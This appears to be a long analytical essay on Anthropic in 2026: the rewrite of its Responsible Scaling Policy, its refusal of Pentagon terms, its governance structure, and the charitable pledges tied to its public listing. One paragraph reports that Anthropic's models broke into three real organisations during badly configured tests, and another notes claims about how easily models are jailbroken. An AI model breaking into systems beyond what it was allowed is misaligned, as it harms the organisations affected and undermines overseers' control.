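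Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could no longer show that its models were safe in biology, but couldn't show that they were dangerous either, so it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers it currently impossible to protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

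### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) takes significant responsibility for it. He said he was excited about the new policy, and didn't present it as a sad necessity.

His best argument is that the pledge distorted the company's judgement of its own models. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. If the company admitted that they had, it would need safeguards that he saw no way to build in time, so it would have to pause, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models hadn't crossed the thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. This fits the experiments on auditors, whose private valuations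 favoured the side they worked for.

Anthropic could also have reduced that pressure by letting outsiders make the judgement. The new policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, though the company says it is already running pilots. Karnofsky wants reviewers with no connections to Anthropic, but says they are hard to find because its employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified for the job. So when employees get rich and fund safety work, their donations could leave fewer people independent enough to check their employer.

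Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic much better at stopping jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Habryka doubts this achieved much, because he thinks it still takes only about ten hours of effort to jailbreak any model. Karnofsky also argues that a company that paused alone would look deluded and help its competitors raise money. He thinks a pause could be right in some future circumstances but doesn't trust himself to specify them in advance.

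### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects to how the company used it. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses. When someone complained in 2023 that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. Habryka thinks assurances like these won employees social acceptance, and that the employees he has in mind are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars.

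Hubinger answers that he was only defending the clarity of the text and never said it couldn't change. He is right about what he said. But people who worry about a company want to know whether it will stop, and a clear rule gives them little assurance if the company can rewrite it.

Defenders of the change also point out that the second version of the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Mowshowitz notes that this exception applied only when a competitor passed the threshold first, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to pass it. The old promise was therefore stronger than the new one, even though it was conditional.

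Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more positively. They thought the realistic alternatives were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the pledge and then use the escape clause, and they preferred an honest retreat to either. But they added that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Twelve days before it published the policy, Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stricter rules.

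In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader was astonished that people had written Karnofsky such long replies without mentioning that his marriage would make him a billionaire. The conflict of interest is real, but Karnofsky had proposed escape clauses in his earlier writing about commitments like those in the policy. Habryka, who accuses other employees of misleading him, found Karnofsky consistent. Karnofsky's argument about distorted tests would be just as good if someone without shares had made it.

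### Refusing the Pentagon

In the same month that Anthropic dropped the pledge, it refused to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Amodei wouldn't accept the Pentagon's terms, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk.

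Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

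ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges thought that, because the company builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear it would block work the military needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law treated openly declared restrictions as a supply chain risk. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

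The contract was worth less than 1% of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in the month the dispute broke out. The larger risk was a fight with the federal government in a year when the company wanted to go public. Refusing may have helped with recruitment, since many AI employees oppose the same uses. But Amodei couldn't know how far the government would go, and the refusal is the best evidence that he will still accept a serious loss for a principle.

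The prospectus gives milder examples. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at cybersecurity, and chose not to build image and video generators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Skipping the generators also saved computing power for its main products, so it may not have been much of a sacrifice.

### The summer pauses and Amodei's essay

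Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer of 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, says the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using some higher-risk training environments. A month before the post, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. Even a company with no interest in safety might have stopped after that, to avoid lawsuits. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A few weeks of partial pauses probably don't meet that condition.

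On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

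The essay fits Karnofsky's view that the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw. Its proposal would also require much less of Anthropic than the old pledge did, since the company would slow down only together with others. On 29 September Anthropic and five other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and went public in November. Neither the release nor the listing contradicts what Amodei wrote, but the company now has public shareholders who would lose money if it slowed down.

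### Who can overrule the founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and two other arrangements determine who chooses its directors. The founders belong to Founder LLC, which owns a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of some directors. Each founder has one vote in the LLC, so any four of the seven can control how it votes. This protects the founders from hostile takeovers and impatient investors, but it doesn't guard against their own mistakes.

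The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect Anthropic's mission from everyone with a financial stake in the company, including the founders. Its trustees own no equity and elect four of the seven directors, while Founder LLC and the other shareholders elect three.

The Trust does not fully control its majority on the board. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats on their own. They need the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove the seventh director. KSL reports that Anthropic used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. When Vox described the plan in 2023, the Trust was going to elect and remove three of five directors, so the share of the board it can choose alone has fallen from 60% to about 43%.

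Staff and investors could also revolt against the trustees, as they did against OpenAI's board, and the trustees would face founders who hold most of the shareholder votes. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that they might not be able to remove a majority of the directors. He thought the questions a listed company must answer in public could matter as much as its formal structure.

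The main safeguard inside Founder LLC is that no founder controls it alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven has a 20% chance of losing interest in safety over ten years. The chance that at least four do is about 3% if they change independently, and 20% if they all change together. The founders have worked together for years, hear much of the same information and own similar amounts of stock, so the chance would probably be well above 3%.

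Founders can lose their place in the LLC if they quit, are removed for cause or sell too many shares. The limit on selling shares stops a founder from cashing out and still running the company. But it also keeps control with people whose wealth depends on the share price, while the Trust relies on people with no such stake.

### Which explanation fits

The claim that the founders' values changed has the least support. In a Slack message meant for staff, Amodei still expressed dislike for the deal he was defending. The refusal to give in to the Pentagon is also hard to explain if he had come to care mainly about money. But his conduct reveals little about the other six founders, whose private views are mostly unknown.

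The founders' record partly reflects who was willing to start Anthropic. People who thought nobody should build such systems wouldn't have done so, but that doesn't mean the founders cared less about safety than their critics did. The founders believed from the beginning that they needed leading models, so some of what looks like a retreat was part of the plan. That doesn't apply to the company's written pledge to pause, which it later withdrew.

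Motivated reasoning is harder to assess. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people not to "always be surprised in the same direction" by Anthropic, and each of the changes above made it easier for the company to grow. But critics chose these examples because they fit that pattern. Habryka, Williams and Freund, who don't stand to gain from Anthropic's growth as its founders do, also concluded that the old policy couldn't work, which suggests that people could reach that belief without a financial motive. The founders' fortunes also depend on their belief that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and that belief has much less support from people without a stake in the company.

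Constraint fits the rewrite and the Gulf money best, because competitors were raising huge sums and the government didn't want to slow anyone down. But the founders had chosen to enter that race, so they share responsibility for the pressure. If competition is holding Anthropic back, its conduct should change when the pressure eases. In its new policy, Anthropic says it will adopt stronger safeguards if it has a clear lead, but it decides for itself when a lead is clear. Mowshowitz thought in April 2026 that it was arguably already in the lead.

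## Anthropic's fortune: who has promised what, and what binds them

Anthropic's leaders withdrew their promise to pause after deciding it was unworkable. Their promise to give away most of their money has hardly been tested, because until recently they had few ways to turn their shares into cash. On 19 November 2026 the company sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, calls this the largest listing in history.

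Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50 but had fallen to $81.91 by the close on 24 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* links the fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares and to worries about the cost of data centres. Almost everything that Anthropic and its staff have promised to charity is in shares, so the value of those promises fell with the share price.

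### Counting the promised shares

The seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Financial Express lists each founder's holdings on 30 September, which range from 241 million to 245 million shares. Together they held 1.70 billion shares, worth $141 billion at $83 a share. 80% of that is $113 billion, close to the $112 billion that the Associated Press gives in a report carried by KSL. The true figure may be a little lower, because the list includes some stock options and, for Dario Amodei, shares subject to voting proxies, which may belong to other people. A founder who kept the promise in full would still have about $4 billion.

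Employees have also pledged shares to charities of their choice. Anthropic matches gifts from longer-serving employees three to one and gifts from newer employees one to one. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting.

The size of the reserve doesn't show how much employees pledged. They pledged about 183 million shares if Anthropic matches every pledge three to one, and 550 million if it matches every pledge one to one. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add $53 billion, at roughly $95 a share. Those figures are consistent if longer-serving staff pledged $15 billion, which Anthropic matches with $45 billion, and newer staff pledged $8 billion, which it matches with $8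 billion. The staff pledges would then total about 242 million shares.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so the average participant would have pledged nearly $9 million at TechCrunch's price, though a few early employees probably pledged much of the total.

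In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic itself commits 5% of its shares, nearly 850 million, to a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline. UA.News reports that the baseline is the listing price. With a listing price of $83, the board could first add to the fund at about $124.50 a share. If it did, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 50% more, so its stake would be worth 2.1 times as much as at listing.

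| Promise | Value at $83 | Who decides where it goes | When the shares can move | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | $113 billion | Each founder | In stages, as sale restrictions end | Nothing, since founders can withdraw |
| Staff pledges | About $20 billion | Each employee | Mostly from spring 2027 | Depends on employees carrying them out |
| Company match | About $46 billion | Follows the employee's gift | When the employee gives | Anthropic's obligation to match |
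| Public Benefit Fund | About $71 billion | Anthropic | No timetable announced in October | Anthropic's own commitment to a fund it owns |

The four promises cover about 3.0 billion shares, worth roughly $250 billion at the listing price. Those shares lost almost $90 billion in value between the first trade and the close on 24 November. TechCrunch's total of $156 billion is lower because it leaves out the founders.

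Anthropic estimates that roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The sums above come to a little under 18%. Rounding or pledges that staff made after September could explain the difference.

### What holds people to their promises

The founders' pledges are voluntary and they can take them back, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out. A charity that was counting on a founder's 80% probably has no legal claim to it. Anthropic's cloud providers have much better protection, because they can sue if the company doesn't pay. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing contracts over the next seven to ten years, and that it can't cancel most of them.

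A founder may also have a reason to give slowly. Founders who sell too many shares can lose their vote in Founder LLC. If that limit covers gifts as well as sales, a founder who gave away 80% of her shares next year might also have to give up her influence over the company. A founder who thinks she makes Anthropic safer could sincerely decide to wait. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold about $280 million of shares to the underwriters, the banks that ran the listing, the day after trading began. That was only about 1.4% of what each of them held, and it is little evidence of their plans for the rest.

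Employees have a stronger reason to keep their pledges because of the match. When a longer-serving employee donates one share, charities receive four, so they lose all four if she decides to keep it. Anthropic also gives employees special shares that carry votes on a few matters, and allots them almost entirely in proportion to what each employee has pledged to charity. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees could together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If so, employees who pledge more have more say in whether to overrule it.

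But such generous terms also make a pledge weaker evidence of commitment. Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times, reports that more than 60 current and former employees have taken Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. About 2,650 are in the matching programme, so most of them have evidently not made the promise that committed effective altruists often make. Some may have joined because a colleague did or because the match was so generous. A match is meant to attract such people, but they may keep their promises less reliably than people who pledged without one.

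The Public Benefit Fund depends on Anthropic's commitment rather than any individual's. It is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which says it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. Shares carry no votes while the fund holds them, and the fund can't use them for lobbying or political donations. As of October, Anthropic had not explained how it would govern the fund. Until it does, a future board under pressure from investors might find it easy to spend the money on projects that also help the business.

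Elon Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". That would be a clumsy way to fund research, but Anthropic couldn't reverse it. Moving the shares to a charity with an independent board could give much of the same protection, though Anthropic would lose some of the flexibility it wanted.

### What the drop-out records imply

Records of earlier pledges suggested that 3% to 18% of people who pledge drop out each year. Suppose the founders and employees all wait five years, and those who haven't dropped out by then give everything they promised. If the share price stays at $83, the expected gifts are as follows.

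| Promise | If nobody drops out | 3% a year | 18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | $113 billion | $97 billion | $42 billion |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | $17 billion | $7 billion |
| Company match | $46 billion | $39 billion | $17 billion |
| Total | $179 billion | $153 billion | $66 billion |

The match falls along with the staff pledges because Anthropic adds shares only when an employee gives. The table excludes the Public Benefit Fund because the rate at which individuals lose interest is no basis for predicting what a company will do.

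These are averages, and because there are only seven founders, their actual total could be very different. Each founder who keeps the pledged money reduces donations by about $16 billion. The founders also work together and hear the same arguments, so if one keeps the money, the others might find it easier to do the same.

The rates come mostly from small groups of people with ordinary incomes. The billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 are closer to the founders in wealth, and those still on the rich list had given away an average of 17.8% of their wealth after fifteen years. The same share of the founders' $141 billion would be about $25 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to the founders, who promised 80% rather than half and think the next few years matter more than the rest of the century, though the 2010 signers also meant to be generous.

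### What has arrived so far

There doesn't seem to be a public total for what Anthropic's founders and employees have given, or for how much of it went to AI safety. The known gifts are small compared with the promises. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying how AI affects workers. UA.News describes this as the fund's first commitment, but in its October announcement Anthropic treated it as an existing promise that the fund might exceed.

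According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, is much closer to what safety advocates had in mind, though it is about 0.02% of the $250 billion.

It is too early to criticize the employees for the small sums they have given, because many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A low total after that would be much stronger evidence against them.

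Nobody has produced a good estimate of how much will go to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the rise of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving to all causes. KSL's report calls this "napkin math". Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects a large windfall for effective altruism, but the movement also funds global health and animal welfare. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that groups tied to effective altruism and AI safety research would be likely recipients, but gave no figure for either.

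If a tenth of the money from the staff pledges and the match went to safety, spread evenly over ten years, the field would receive about $660 million a year at $83 a share, assuming everyone gives. It would receive about $240 million a year if pledgers first dropped out at the higher rate for five years. Going by Manifund's estimate, the first amount might double the field's spending, and even the second would be a large increase.

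Other causes are competing for the same donors and have good arguments. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing inspired many effective altruists, called the boom a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. An employee who joined Anthropic because she feared AI and then gives her shares to poor families hasn't become selfish. But if she justified her job by saying the money would pay for safety research, she has dropped the part of the plan that was supposed to make up for the risk.

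Charities may also struggle to use so much money well. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for what would limit its growth. It found that many recipients need a mobile phone, which it can supply for about $15, and it has been raising money to buy many more. A safety research group that wants to grow tenfold has a harder problem, because it has to find experienced researchers.

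### Should they give early?

People who expect powerful AI soon have a reason to give soon. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks the sense of "extreme peril" around AI should make these donors feel more urgency than earlier ones did, though he knows of few technology executives who have "actually managed to empty the safe". Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, is more confident and says people in AI are already giving. Daffy provides donor-advised funds and works with Anthropic, so he would benefit if they gave early.

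If an employee has an 18% chance of abandoning her pledge over the next year, waiting until then to give increases her expected gift only if the share price rises from $83 to more than $101. At a 3% chance, $86 would be enough. Anthropic's shares traded well above $101 on their first day and well below $86 five days later, so she can't be sure they will reach either price by next year.

However, waiting has paid extremely well so far. The Decoder reports that Anthropic bought back shares from staff in 2025 at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion. The listing valued it at about 24 times that. Each share has risen by less, because the company has issued new ones since, but an employee who sold $2 million worth and gave away the cash almost certainly gave far less than she could have by waiting. On the other hand, $2 million might have kept a small research group running in 2025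 that a later donation would have come too late to save.

An employee can avoid part of this choice by giving the shares themselves to a donor-advised fund as soon as Anthropic lets her. If she thinks the charities' money depends too much on one company, she can ask the fund to sell the shares. TechCrunch expects that such funds may limit the early effects of the gifts. A donor who believes the danger is close should therefore also set a deadline for the fund to pay everything out, and ask someone to remind her of it.

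Coefficient Giving is already acting on the expectation that others will give. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, and in July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says it wants to spend faster in response to the boom. This gets money to charities before Anthropic's employees can sell their shares. But those charities may then hire people in expectation of a fortune that shrinks before it reaches them, a risk that FTX's grantees know well.

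### Critics who need the money

Safety groups do some work that could hurt Anthropic. They test its models for dangerous abilities, comment on its safety policies and campaign for laws that would slow it down. If they come to rely on its shareholders for funding, they may hesitate to publish a harsh finding. Holden Karnofsky said this prospect was part of the reason Anthropic had difficulty finding independent reviewers.

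Charities have begun to court these employees. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, has got to know a couple of them and thinks it may matter more to know the advisers who plan their giving. He expects soon-to-be billionaires to get calls from anyone who can find their phone numbers, so his group tries to be "gentle and slow and respectful". That is ordinary courtesy from a charity that studies wild animals, but a group that evaluates Anthropic's models would have to be gentle with people whose work it might need to condemn in public.

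Shorb also says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That lesson is harder to apply when many donors own shares in the same company. A testing group might have a budget of $10 million and 20 donors who give $500,000 each. No donor supplies more than 5%, but if 14 of them own Anthropic shares, 70% of the budget depends on Anthropic's share price and on informal conversations among its staff. If the group published a report that alarmed investors, its own funding could shrink, even if every donor admired the report.

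A group that judges AI companies could turn down money from Anthropic's employees and go to the field's older funders. But two of those funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic, and what they can give away presumably still depends partly on their shares. The OpenAI Foundation is rich enough to replace them, but its wealth comes from Anthropic's main competitor. A donor with no stake in any AI company has therefore become much more valuable to such a group than the size of her donation would suggest.

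This problem has limits, because thousands of employees will each decide for themselves, and not all of them admire their employer's choices. Evan Hubinger, for example, publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning. Employees like him may be especially willing to fund outside criticism, since they know what outsiders should look for. A group could even become more outspoken if their gifts free it from a single dominant funder.

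Donors could make it easier for groups to criticise Anthropic by giving them several years' funding at once, so that they can publish without worrying about next year's grant. Donors could also give through an intermediary that doesn't tell the group whose money it is. The group would still know roughly where most of the field's funding comes from, but it couldn't tailor a report to please a particular donor. Under either arrangement, a group would still hope for future grants, and that hope may influence it as much as the grants it has.

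### The argument over who has been corrupted

Effective altruists disagree about whether money from Anthropic has already done damage. In replies to *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, a post on the EA Forum, some readers doubted that anyone had been corrupted. The founders' history partly supports them. Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they shared a car to an event and spent the ride discussing which charities could do the most good. If so, their interest in charity came long before the fortune. But Kaplan told the story in 2025, when Anthropic was already worth billions, and the conversation didn't require two students with little money to give anything up.

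A pledge made before donors can sell their shares is also weak evidence for either side, because those who will keep it and those who will later change their minds would both sign it now. Donors' choices in spring 2027 will be more informative, especially those of employees who can sell enough to retire and still have to decide what to do with the rest.

Funding can affect which research gets done even if those who doubt that anyone was corrupted are right. A researcher may report each result truthfully but choose to study risks from open-source models this year because that project was easier to fund than an audit of Anthropic. The audit then doesn't happen, though her values haven't changed and she may not have reasoned badly. We would learn more about this problem from a survey of safety groups' budgets and the projects they turned down than from a debate over anyone's character.

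Critics outside the movement object to these donors even if wealth doesn't change them. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, regrets that the listing has made so many effective altruists and sympathisers rich. Dagens PS describes a more general criticism, that billionaires who choose which problems matter most gain too much influence over society. Keeping the pledges wouldn't answer that criticism, because the seven founders would still decide where the promised $113 billion goes, and donors who give as promised would have more influence over public life than those who spend the money on themselves.
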